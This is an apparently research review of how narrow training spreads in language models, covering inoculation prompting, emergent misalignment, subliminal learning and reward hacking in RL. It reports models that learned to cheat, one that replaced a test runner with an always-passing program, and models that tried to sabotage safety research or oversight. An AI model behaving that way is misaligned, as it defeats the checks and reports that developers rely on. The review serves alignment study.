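These results are hard to explain if training strengthens whatever computations are active. An instruction to speak Spanish presumably makes the computations for speaking Spanish more active, yet the model ends up less likely to speak it. According to Tan and colleagues, the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

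Suppose a model's logit for cheating is the sum of a general tendency, which is always active and starts at −2, and the influence of the training prompt, which starts at 4 if the prompt asks for cheating and at 0 if it is irrelevant. Training on examples of cheating continues until the model cheats 99% of the time with the training prompt, which requires a logit of 4.6. If there is a prompt, gradient descent splits the increase equally between the two, because both are fully active.

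| Training prompt | Chance of cheating with it, before training | Increase in logit needed | Increase in general tendency | Chance of cheating without it, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 0.990 |
| Irrelevant | 0.119 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 0.785 |
| Asks for cheating | 0.881 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.331 |

The prompt that asks for cheating helps because it reduces how much training has to change the model, and half of the remaining change is tied to the prompt. With an irrelevant prompt, half of the change is also tied to the prompt, but the total change is not reduced.

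Wichers and colleagues propose a similar formula. If T is the strength of a trait, training with an inoculation prompt changes it, in tests without the prompt, by

$$\Delta T_{\text{neutral}} = k \, \big(T^{*} - T_{\text{prompt}}\big)$$

Here T* is the level of the trait in the training data, T_prompt is the level that the prompt elicits before training, and k is the share of the learned change that carries over when the prompt is absent. In the example above, k is 1/2 for either prompt when the trait is measured by the logit. Training should leave the trait unchanged if the prompt already elicits as much of it as the data contain, and reduce it if the prompt elicits more.

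The formula suggests choosing prompts that strongly elicit the unwanted trait. In four tests, the correlation between how strongly a prompt elicited the trait and how well it inoculated against it was 0.57 for hacking, 0.57 for sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. When GPT-4.1 mini trained on playful, brief answers with a prompt requesting brevity, it learned almost all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. But when it trained on empathetic, playful answers with a prompt requesting playfulness, it failed to learn empathy too. The formula can explain failures such as this one, because playful answers tend to be empathetic and the prompt had elicited both traits.

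But elicitation can't be the whole explanation. None of the instructions made Qwen-2-7B hack before training, so the formula predicts that they would not inoculate it, yet some worked very well. Small changes in wording can also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

Tan and colleagues tested whether a prompt can rely on an association the model has only just learned. They taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Using the prompt "You are Bob" during this second training reduced later use of Spanish about as well as a direct request for Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, so such an association is not always enough.

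### Preventative steering

The same puzzle arises with preventative steering, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They add the direction that represents an unwanted trait to the model's internal activity during training and remove it afterwards, which reduces how much of the trait the model acquires. The formula in Wichers and colleagues also covers this case, with the added direction in place of the prompt.

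Steering conflicts with the slogan more directly than inoculation prompting does, because the researchers add the activity themselves. Steering increases the activity term in the product rule, but it also makes the unwanted output more likely, which reduces the error term.

Suppose a trait feature normally has an activity of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 2, and everything else lowers the logit of the unwanted answer by 3, so the logit is −2. Suppose also that only this weight can change, and that training again continues until the unwanted answer has a probability of 99%.

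| Activity during training | Error before training | First change in the weight | Chance of the unwanted answer without steering, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no steering) | 0.881 | +0.440 | 0.990 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | +0.750 | 0.385 |
| 3.0 | 0.047 | +0.142 | 0.150 |

With moderate steering, the first update strengthens the trait's weight more than it would without steering, which fits the idea that updates reinforce active computations. Over the whole of training, however, the weight grows less, because a more active feature needs a smaller weight to produce the same output. With strong steering, even the first change is smaller. So training can strengthen a highly active computation very little if the network already produces the target behaviour.

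This explanation is less complete for reinforcement learning, where the model has to produce an answer before training can reward it. The average update is then proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of cheating. That product is 0.105 whether p is 0.119, as it is without a prompt, or 0.881, as it is with one, so asking the model to cheat does not weaken the first update. If the model would otherwise almost never have cheated, the request makes the first update stronger. Inoculation can still help in the long run, because the logit doesn't have to rise as far and the prompt's influence can absorb part of the change.

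### Whether the trait is gone or confined

When training partly changes how the model responds to the prompt, the model still learns the trait but shows it mainly when the prompt is present. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports that even arbitrary prompts can have this effect if they stay the same throughout training, as the irrelevant prompt did in the example. Wanted traits can also become tied to the prompt in this way. Rephrasing the prompt during training reduces the problem. This fits a result in *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), where inoculation protected better when the researchers used fewer different prompts, since the model can more easily link a trait to a prompt that varies less.

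A comment in *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, a thread by a Redwood Research researcher, calls this "fake" inoculation. It describes an experiment in which Alex Cloud trained a model on harmful behaviour under an inoculation prompt. The model behaved well without the prompt, but when given the prompt, it was more broadly misaligned than a model trained on the same data with no prompt. A random string worked about as well as a meaningful instruction.

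Confinement doesn't explain everything, though. It should affect all the traits in the data equally, but the models Tan and colleagues trained no longer wrote in Spanish and still wrote in capitals, although GPT-4.1 used capitals less often than it did without inoculation. When Wichers and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1 in 32 comparisons, so nearly all of the learned change carried over to prompts without the instruction.

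Other models clearly retained the trait. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on data that can lead them to identify as Hitler. After inoculation with a prompt about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might have, none of the models' answers identified them as Hitler without a system prompt, but 90% did when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt. Close paraphrases had a similar effect, but removing "well-known" or "20th-century" from the prompt prevented it.

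Predicting which prompts will bring a trait back also requires judging what the network treats as similar. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) inoculated a model with prompts containing an invented token. Prompts that negated the instruction often still brought out the misbehaviour, so the model had learned to respond to the token more than to its meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of a trait when they put the model in an internal state closer to its state during training. Similarity of internal state predicted the result better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

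### When the prompt gets the credit

Mallen argues that in reinforcement learning, the model should see the inoculation prompt while it generates its answers, as well as during the update. He noticed that Wichers and colleagues needed quite specific prompts in supervised training, while general ones worked in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. If a well-behaved model cheats under a prompt that permits cheating, the prompt is probably the reason. Reward can then strengthen the link between the prompt and the cheating, and the cheating is likely to disappear when the prompt is removed. Under recontextualization, the model generates its answers without the inoculation prompt, so Mallen sees less reason to expect the update to link any cheating to that prompt.

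Azarbal asked how this could work, since the update contains no information about the original prompt beyond what is in the text. Mallen agreed that it doesn't, but argued that different prompts produce different kinds of cheating. Suppose that method A is the most likely way to cheat under the inoculation prompt, and method B under a neutral one. The inoculation prompt already favours A, so an update can make A more likely after that prompt by increasing the prompt's influence. The prompt does not favour B, so rewarding B is more likely to create a general tendency to cheat. Azarbal found this a clear explanation of why generating answers under the inoculation prompt might work better.

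The arithmetic of a gradient step partly supports Mallen. Below the last layer, units change in proportion to the influence they already have, so those that respond to the prompt change more for A than for B. But the weights that connect them to the answer change in both cases. A and B differ more in how much remains to be learned. The inoculation prompt is irrelevant for method B. In the earlier example, training with an irrelevant prompt left a 0.785 chance of cheating without the prompt, compared with 0.331 after training with a prompt that asked for cheating.

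If Mallen is right, the reason for a rewarded action can affect later behaviour. Two models could earn the same reward for cheating, one because its prompt permitted it and the other without permission, and only the second would go on to cheat in general. But this happens because the prompt is still present when training computes the gradient and already makes the rewarded answer likely.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the prompt also affects what the model writes. A model that cheats after being told not to may write that it knows it is breaking the rules. Training on such text could spread the attitude behind it, even if the update pairs the text with a more permissive prompt, much as remarks about tests spread in the experiment with honest answers.

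Mallen calls his account a hypothesis and suggests a way to combine the two methods. The model would answer without the inoculation prompt, which should lead to less cheating. Training would then discard any answer that is too unlikely under the inoculation prompt. The model could plausibly have given the remaining answers with the prompt, so the update would be less likely to change its behaviour in general.

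## How widely does training on one narrow task change a language model?

Gradient overlap shows how far one small update spreads, but a training run consists of hundreds or thousands of updates, and their side effects can add up or cancel out. To test the scope claim over whole training runs, researchers train a language model on one narrow behaviour and test it on something unrelated. Most of these experiments use supervised training, in which the model imitates answers that someone else has chosen. Results from reinforcement learning have varied much more.

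### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, used supervised training to teach GPT-4o to write insecure code. The training data paired 6,000 requests for Python code with answers containing security flaws that the users had not asked for and the answers did not mention. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. According to *Conditional misalignment*, about 20% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

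Betley and colleagues trained two sets of control models. One set learned from secure code written for the same requests, and the other learned from the same insecure code, but with users explicitly asking for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither set became broadly misaligned, so learning to write insecure code isn't enough to cause broad misalignment. The researchers suggested that an explicit request explains the flaws without assuming the assistant has bad intentions.

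Models in the second control can also give misaligned answers, depending on the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4.1 models trained on code with security flaws that the user had requested behaved well on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question came with a note about preparing a class, similar to the one used in training. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note.

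Mixing insecure code with harmless conversations had a similar effect. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and 22.3% for models trained on only 20% insecure code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

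A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the logit of a harmful answer is the sum of a general tendency, which is always active and starts at −4.6, and the influence of a unit that detects code, which starts at 0. Training on insecure code continues until the chance of a harmful answer to a coding request is 99%, which requires a logit of 4.6. Both parts are fully active during this training, so gradient descent splits the required increase of 9.2 equally, raising each by 4.6. If the data also include harmless conversations that hold the general tendency at −4.6, the code unit has to supply all 9.2.

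| Situation | Chance of harm before training | After insecure code only | After insecure code and harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding request | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Question that activates the code unit at half strength | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary question | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The harmless data prevent harmful answers to ordinary questions, but the model still answers harmfully half the time when a question partly resembles code. How far a trained behaviour spreads therefore depends on the rest of the training data, and a model can pass a general test but still misbehave on questions the test doesn't cover.

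### Features that the affected models share

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that narrow training in domains other than code can also make a model broadly misaligned. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight such domains, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Each set of wrong answers had this effect, and the matching sets of correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Versions of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as versions with it.

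To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activity into features, in this case 2.1 million, only a few of which are active at once. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity on the test questions had risen most during training, then steered the model by adding or subtracting each feature's direction. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original GPT-4o misaligned and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.

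The strongest feature, labeled the "toxic persona", responds most in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Its activity rose more in every misaligned model examined than in any aligned one. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, and training on obviously bad advice raised the activity of some of these more than training on subtly bad advice did.

Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns many characters from its original training text, and that narrow training on bad answers amplifies the characters who would give them. These characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model does too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). When they searched a million web documents for the sources of these features, they found recurring stories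 about villains and domination. Training had also suppressed features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant, so strengthening bad characters was only part of the change.

Further training can reverse this spread as easily as narrow training causes it. Wang and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, then removed nearly all the resulting misalignment by training it on 120 examples of secure code. Training it instead on 120 examples of good health advice, which is unrelated to code, left 0.5% of its answers misaligned.

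### Traces on unrelated text

If narrow training raises a general tendency, the change should be detectable even on text unrelated to the training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports such a change. The researchers ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after narrow supervised training and averaged the difference in its middle-layer activity over the first few tokens. When they amplified this difference and added it to the trained model's activity, the model wrote text resembling its training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking wrote about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

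An AI agent also used the differences to try to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. It identified the general subject for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with them. Without the differences, it identified the subject for 39% with up to 50 exchanges.

The researchers attribute the traces to overfitting. When all the training examples share a subject, the model can predict them better by representing that subject all the time. By the product rule, the always-active parts of the network get a gradient on every example, and here these gradients keep pointing the same way. To check this, they took the direction in which the trained model's activity differed from the original model's, and reset the activity along it to its original level. All three models they tested then got worse at predicting the training data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

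Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples greatly reduced the traces, and broad chat training left few or none. The change is therefore broad partly because the training data are narrow. This limits what such experiments can show about commercial models, whose developers mix many kinds of data.

### Traits that pass through strings of numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that a behaviour can spread through training data that contains neither that behaviour nor anything like it, unlike the data in the experiments described so far. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any reference to owls. After training on these numbers without the instruction, a "student" model named owls as its favourite animal more often. This worked mainly when the two models had started from the same weights.

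Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain why. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and f_θ(x) one of the network's outputs for an input x. The teacher takes one small gradient step Δθ_T that lowers some loss, such as a measure of how rarely it chooses owls. The student then takes a step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's on any input x. To a first approximation, the difference between the outputs is the inner product of the output's gradient and the teacher's step, so the student's step is

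$$\Delta\theta_S \approx \eta \, \big(\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x) \cdot \Delta\theta_T\big) \, \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)$$

Taking the inner product with the teacher's step gives

$$\Delta\theta_S \cdot \Delta\theta_T \approx \eta \, \big(\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x) \cdot \Delta\theta_T\big)^2 \geq 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's step, whatever x is about. The teacher's step followed the negative gradient of its loss, so a small enough step by the student can't raise that loss and usually lowers it.

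The agent from the kitchen and garden example can serve as a teacher. After its first rewarded meal in the kitchen, its kitchen, garden and food weights were 1.269, 1 and 0.269. A student with the original weights of 1, 1 and 0 is trained to match the teacher's logit in the garden only, with a learning rate of 0.5. The teacher's garden logit is 0.269 higher than the student's, so the student's garden and food weights each rise by 0.134. The higher food weight raises the student's probability of eating in the kitchen from 0.73 to 0.76, although it was not trained there. If the student's garden weight had started at 2, its garden logit would have been higher than the teacher's. Training would then have lowered the food weight, and the probability of eating in the kitchen would have fallen to 0.65.

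The theorem guarantees the direction of the effect but not its size. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) expresses the transfer as a chain of gradient overlaps, so the transfer is close to zero when the gradients for the imitated inputs are nearly at right angles to those for the teacher's task. The theorem also covers only one gradient step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied a small image network that picked up a trait by imitating only the teacher outputs that don't represent digits. The imitation and trait gradients stayed weakly aligned throughout training, and this alignment contributed to the transfer.

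In language models, most of the effect seems to go through a single direction in the model's internal activity. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found this direction by averaging the difference in a model's activity with and without an instruction such as "You love cats." Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activity the same way. When they removed the direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. Resetting the student's learned direction after training removed more than half of the trait. A direction also affects which numbers a model writes, but it does so differently in different models, which would explain why a student with other weights learns nothing about cats.

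The transfer has little to do with meaning. Student models also picked up random directions, though these had no recognisable effect on behaviour. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that the link between an instruction and the resulting numbers is essentially random, so an instruction about lions and one about tigers need not produce similar numbers.

The effect also depends on the training method. Blank and colleagues saw it only with low-rank training, which adjusts a model through small added matrices instead of changing all its weights. Plain gradient descent, which the theorem assumes, did not transfer the trait because a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates. Adam did transfer it, because it rescales each weight's update and so allowed the weaker signal to have an effect.

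### Reinforcement learning on wrong answers and on cheating

These results all concern imitation, where the training text comes from outside the model or from the model in a different state. Reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with graders that rewarded inaccurate answers about code, health, law or car maintenance, and found significant misalignment in many cases. Models rewarded for bad advice mentioned other characters, such as a "bad boy" persona, in their written reasoning much more often than models rewarded for good advice.

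An answer that a model learns to imitate contains a lot of information about its writer, whereas a reward is a single number. Since training with rewards can still produce general misalignment, Wang and colleagues infer that such misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. After training with rewards, a version of o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary version, a difference that had not appeared in supervised training. This fits the formula for the expected update, which weights each answer by how often the model gives it.

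Developers may accidentally reward cheating, though few would deliberately reward bad advice. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then gave it reinforcement learning in coding environments from the company's own training, where these tricks worked. Around the time the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety research.

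*Conditional misalignment* recounts that later safety training removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. Inoculation prompts, which permit the cheating, reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still learned to cheat. When the researchers instead added the permission to finished attempts and trained the model on them with supervised learning, it still became misaligned. This supports Mallen's view that the model should see the inoculation prompt while it generates its answers.

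Other researchers tried in 2026 to produce the same spread by reinforcement learning alone. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b in varied coding environments with many different loopholes, and both models learned to cheat without being told how. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in one environment it replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. The models also cheated more in some new environments, especially those that resembled the training ones.

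However, the models showed little wider misalignment, and their scores stayed near zero on Anthropic's tests for sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and similar behaviour. The researchers also tried to provoke misalignment by adding a prompt that described cheating as evil, reasoning that a model rewarded for defying it might become generally disobedient. The models kept cheating, but their other behaviour did not change.

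Two other results fall in between. A team repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models and got consistent cheating but inconsistent misalignment, much of it from a single test in which the model could frame a colleague. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems. These models scored 0% on the study's main misalignment test, but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

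### When good behaviour spreads

Reinforcement learning can also spread good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, replaced 5% of a normal OpenAI training mix with conversations that test traits such as honesty, openness to correction and caution about risks. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response, which determined the reward. On 44 of 53 separate tests of safety and benefit to users, the resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher, though it did significantly worse on three.

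In a stricter test, the added conversations were all about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This is a large change, given that the health conversations were a small part of the data and did not involve this kind of behaviour.

Part of the improvement could have come from the model refusing more often. In the model trained on all the domains, refusals on the safety tests rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

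The most informative control used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. It produced no significant improvement on any of ten tests, while rewarding the beneficial traits improved results on seven. Both models would have had the same activity on these conversations at the start of training, so if reward strengthened everything that was active, they should have changed in similar ways. The result instead fits the expected update, which depends on differences in reward.

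### Why cheating spreads in some models and not in others

Kimi and GPT-OSS both became misaligned after supervised training on insecure code, so both are capable of emergent misalignment. The difference must come at least partly from how they learned to cheat.

Anthropic's invented documents may have taught the model to treat different tricks as examples of a single trait, cheating, which it already associated with bad characters. Rewarding any one trick would then strengthen the trait. But the documents can't be essential, because Anthropic also found misalignment when it used no documents and described the tricks in the prompt instead. That description might serve the same purpose.

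Another explanation is that training strengthens whatever distinguishes high-reward answers from low-reward ones. In the health conversations, the criteria rewarded honesty and caution directly, so a general disposition towards them would have earned more reward. In the varied coding environments, success depended on finding a trick that worked, and ill will towards people would not have helped, so training should strengthen a set of tricks without changing the model's character. This fits Kimi and GPT-OSS well, but malice presumably earned no extra reward in Anthropic's environments either. It may have spread there because the model already associated it with cheating.

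How much a model changes may also depend on whether it is trained with supervised or reinforcement learning. Supervised learning can train a model on answers it would hardly ever give, which creates large error signals. In *Conditional misalignment*, certain prompts brought out more misalignment when the model had been trained on answers it was less likely to give. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, so they are usually ones it was already more likely to give, and learning them requires less of a change in character.

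Finally, the models that only seemed to cheat may have had misalignment that the tests missed. The experiments with fish recipes and Python strings show that revealing misalignment can require a very specific cue. Anthropic's tests of agents were fairly broad, so missed misalignment is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the near-zero scores do not rule it out.

### Was a general computation active all along?

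The scope claim clearly fails if the rewarded computation is "writing insecure code" or "giving health advice". A defender of shard theory can reply that these descriptions are too narrow. Training may have strengthened a persona that was already active when the model wrote the code and is also active when it discusses politics or medicine. On this reading, training changed behaviour only where the persona was active, which was in almost every context.

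The shared features support this reply because they come from the original training text and control behaviour in many domains. But, as with the appeal to similar situations, the reply is informative only if someone can identify the persona before training and show that it contributed to the trained answers. Finding that a feature is active after training isn't enough, because training may have connected it to the task for the first time.

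A method from OpenAI could help to settle the matter. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, distinguish between features that could cause an answer and features that did. They estimate a feature's actual contribution by

$$\delta = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d\big)$$

where d is the feature's direction, a is the model's activity on the prompt, ā is its average activity over many prompts, and g is the rate at which the answer becomes less likely as the activity changes. The first factor measures whether more of the feature would make the answer likelier, and the second whether the feature was more active than usual. A feature with a large first factor and a second factor of zero could have caused the answer but did not.

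They applied this to a model that already gave misaligned answers after training on bad health information, and to another that too readily endorsed users' beliefs. The same feature ranked highest in both. It responds to provocative and extreme language, and adding it to well-behaved models increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%. One feature can therefore cause quite different kinds of bad behaviour, but these results don't show whether it was active before the training that made the models misbehave.

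To test whether the persona feature was already active, researchers could calculate how much it contributes, in the original model, to each answer that training will reward. If it was active, its contribution should be positive, and training on the answers where it contributes most should make the behaviour spread furthest. If its contribution is close to zero and the behaviour spreads just as far, then training recruited a computation that had not contributed to the rewarded answers. Sorting the answers this way would be a cleaner test than suppressing the feature during training, because the steering experiments show that changing a feature's activity also changes how much the model needs to learn.

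Subliminal learning looks like a case of recruitment. The student writes numbers without any instruction about cats, so the direction for loving cats is presumably no more active than usual. Yet Blank and colleagues found that the gradients with respect to the student's activations had a small but consistent component along that kind of direction, and over thousands of examples the Adam optimizer turned it into a lasting preference. It is still unknown whether emergent misalignment also involves recruitment. The answer may differ between supervised training, where someone else wrote the bad answers, and reinforcement learning, where the model produces them itself.

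## Which internal parts of a language model change under reinforcement learning?

If reinforcement learning strengthens an existing computation, the model should have the same parts after training, some with more influence than before. If it recruits a computation for a new purpose, the model should have new links between parts, or new parts. Researchers have compared weights, circuits and features before and after training. The results for weights are the most striking but also the easiest to misread.

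### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compares the weights of ten language models before and after reinforcement learning. It covers seven training methods, including DPO, which it counts as reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised training left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps.

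Separate runs also tended to change the same weights. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with the 37% expected by chance. When the data and the training method differed too, 59% of the weights that changed in a DPO run also changed in the other run, compared with the 23% expected by chance.

A follow-up experiment repeated two training runs with all the other weights frozen. Every weight ended up within 0.0001 of its value in the original run, and test scores were slightly higher. The changed weights were spread fairly evenly over almost all of the model's weight matrices, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that reinforcement learning finds and strengthens one small circuit. *Sparsity Curse* (2026), however, found most of the changes in the middle layers.

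### Rounding and sensitivity

Most of the unchanged weights did receive updates. Models usually compute with weights in bfloat16, a number format with two or three significant digits, and rounding to this format erases any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small updates add up. A typical learning rate in reinforcement learning is 0.000003, and Adam's steps are about that size. A weight of 0.02 must move by about 0.00008 before its rounded value changes, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction. A weight of 0.0005 can change in a single step.

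*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same rounded value from one step to the next. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that after one update to a model with 30 billion weights, more than 99% of the rounded values were unchanged, compared with only 0.54% of the higher-precision values.

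The original count was also flawed because it classed a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001, which can be a large change for a very small weight. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted with a threshold that depends on the weight's size. In the models they examined, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised training. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate enough for the small steps to change the stored weights.

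Rounding alone doesn't explain why different runs change the same weights. In five runs from one starting model, with different data and algorithms, Zhu and colleagues found that the changed weights formed stripes along the rows and columns of the weight matrices. They attribute this to the geometry of the pretrained model. Each step of reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour only slightly, and such steps tend to avoid the directions in which the weights have the most influence. To test this, they scrambled two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. After training, the overlap with an unscrambled run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high in the others.

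The scrambled and unscrambled models computed the same thing before training, but training changed different weights in each. Which weights change depends partly on how the network stores a computation, so a list of changed weights can't identify the computation by itself.

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, predict where learning will concentrate by measuring how sensitive the model's own answers are to each weight:

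$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The average runs over questions x and the model's own answers y. They prove that the expected gradient g_i of a weight can't exceed a limit set by this sensitivity:

$$|g_i| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(r - \bar r)^2\right]}\,\sqrt{F_i}$$

Here r is the reward for an answer and r̄ is the average reward for that question. If the model answers each question correctly a quarter of the time and correct answers earn 1, the first factor is 0.43. The second factor doesn't depend on the reward, so the pretrained model largely determines which weights can get a large gradient. Training only the most sensitive 0.1% of weights in Qwen3-1.7B-Base gave 85% of the improvement from full training, and training 5% gave 99%.

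The explanation for low sensitivity is also a problem for the claim that updates reinforce the computations that caused the rewarded output. After the words "She drank a cup of", a computation that favours liquids raises the logits of both "tea" and "coffee". If it raises them equally and no other word is likely, making it slightly stronger changes neither word's probability, so a reward for writing "tea" gives it no gradient. Yet the computation is active, and without it the model might not have named a drink at all.

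Training many different sets of weights can produce much the same improvement, which suggests that the weights changed by reinforcement learning do not form one special circuit. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026) tested 20 random selections of 1% of the weights in small Qwen2.5 models. Nearly all did as well as full training or better, although any two selections had hardly any weights in common. Performance held up reasonably well down to 0.05% of the weights and fell sharply at 0.01%. The method required raising the learning rate at least a hundredfold, and runs collapsed more often than in full training. Location still matters, because random selections did much worse than the most sensitive weights in the sensitivity experiment.

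### Few weights, low rank and few functions

An update also has a rank, which is the number of independent patterns of input activity for which it changes the matrix's output. Rank can be very different from the number of changed weights, as three possible changes to a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix show.

| Change | Share of weights changed | Rank | Inputs whose effect changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each weight on the diagonal rises by 0.01 | 0.1% | 1,000 | All of them |
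| Every weight rises by 0.01 | 100% | 1 | Any whose signals don't add up to zero |
| One weight rises by 0.01 | 0.0001% | 1 | Any that activate that weight's sender |

Neither number measures how many of the model's functions change. For example, the single weight in the last row might carry the output of a feature that is active only in chess problems, or of one that is active in every sentence.

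Mukherjee and colleagues found that updates from reinforcement learning had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, nevertheless found that one direction per matrix was enough to reproduce almost all of the improvement in reasoning. They split the total change to each matrix into pieces of rank one, ordered by size:

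$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^{\mathsf T}$$

Each piece responds to one input pattern v_i by adding the output pattern u_i, with strength σ_i. The researchers kept only the largest piece in each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the whole change and added it to the original model. On average, this model reached 99.17% of the fully trained model's accuracy. After supervised training, they needed many more pieces. The two findings are compatible because rank is the number of pieces, including very small ones.

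The paper says this result recovers over 99% of the performance gain, but that figure is a ratio to the fully trained model's accuracy. If the original model scored 60% and the fully trained one 80%, a ratio of 99.17% would mean a score of 79.3%, or about 97% of the gain. Several of the other large pieces also improved reasoning considerably on their own, so the improvement is not confined to the largest piece. A model with 36 layers and seven matrices per layer would also still have 252 such directions, one for each matrix.

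A single token's gradient for a whole matrix has rank one, because it multiplies one pattern of errors by one pattern of incoming activity. If one direction dominates the total change, many tokens' updates had similar patterns. The input pattern they share could be specific, such as a feature for doubt about a calculation, or it could be activity present on every token. In the second case, the change would act like a bias and affect nearly everything the model writes. In one example from Cai and colleagues, a model with only the largest pieces of the change opened its solution to a geometry problem with the same chatty sentence as the fully trained model. This shared opening looks more like a general way of answering than a stronger geometry circuit.

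### Circuits and features before and after training

Comparing circuits tests more directly whether a model's functions change. In an early study by Prakash and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), fine-tuning strengthened a circuit that the model already used for entity tracking (following which things have which properties). The same review cites work by Lee and colleagues (2024) in which DPO left a pretrained ability in place but trained the model to bypass it. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also cites evidence that fine-tuning often modifies existing mechanisms without replacing them entirely.

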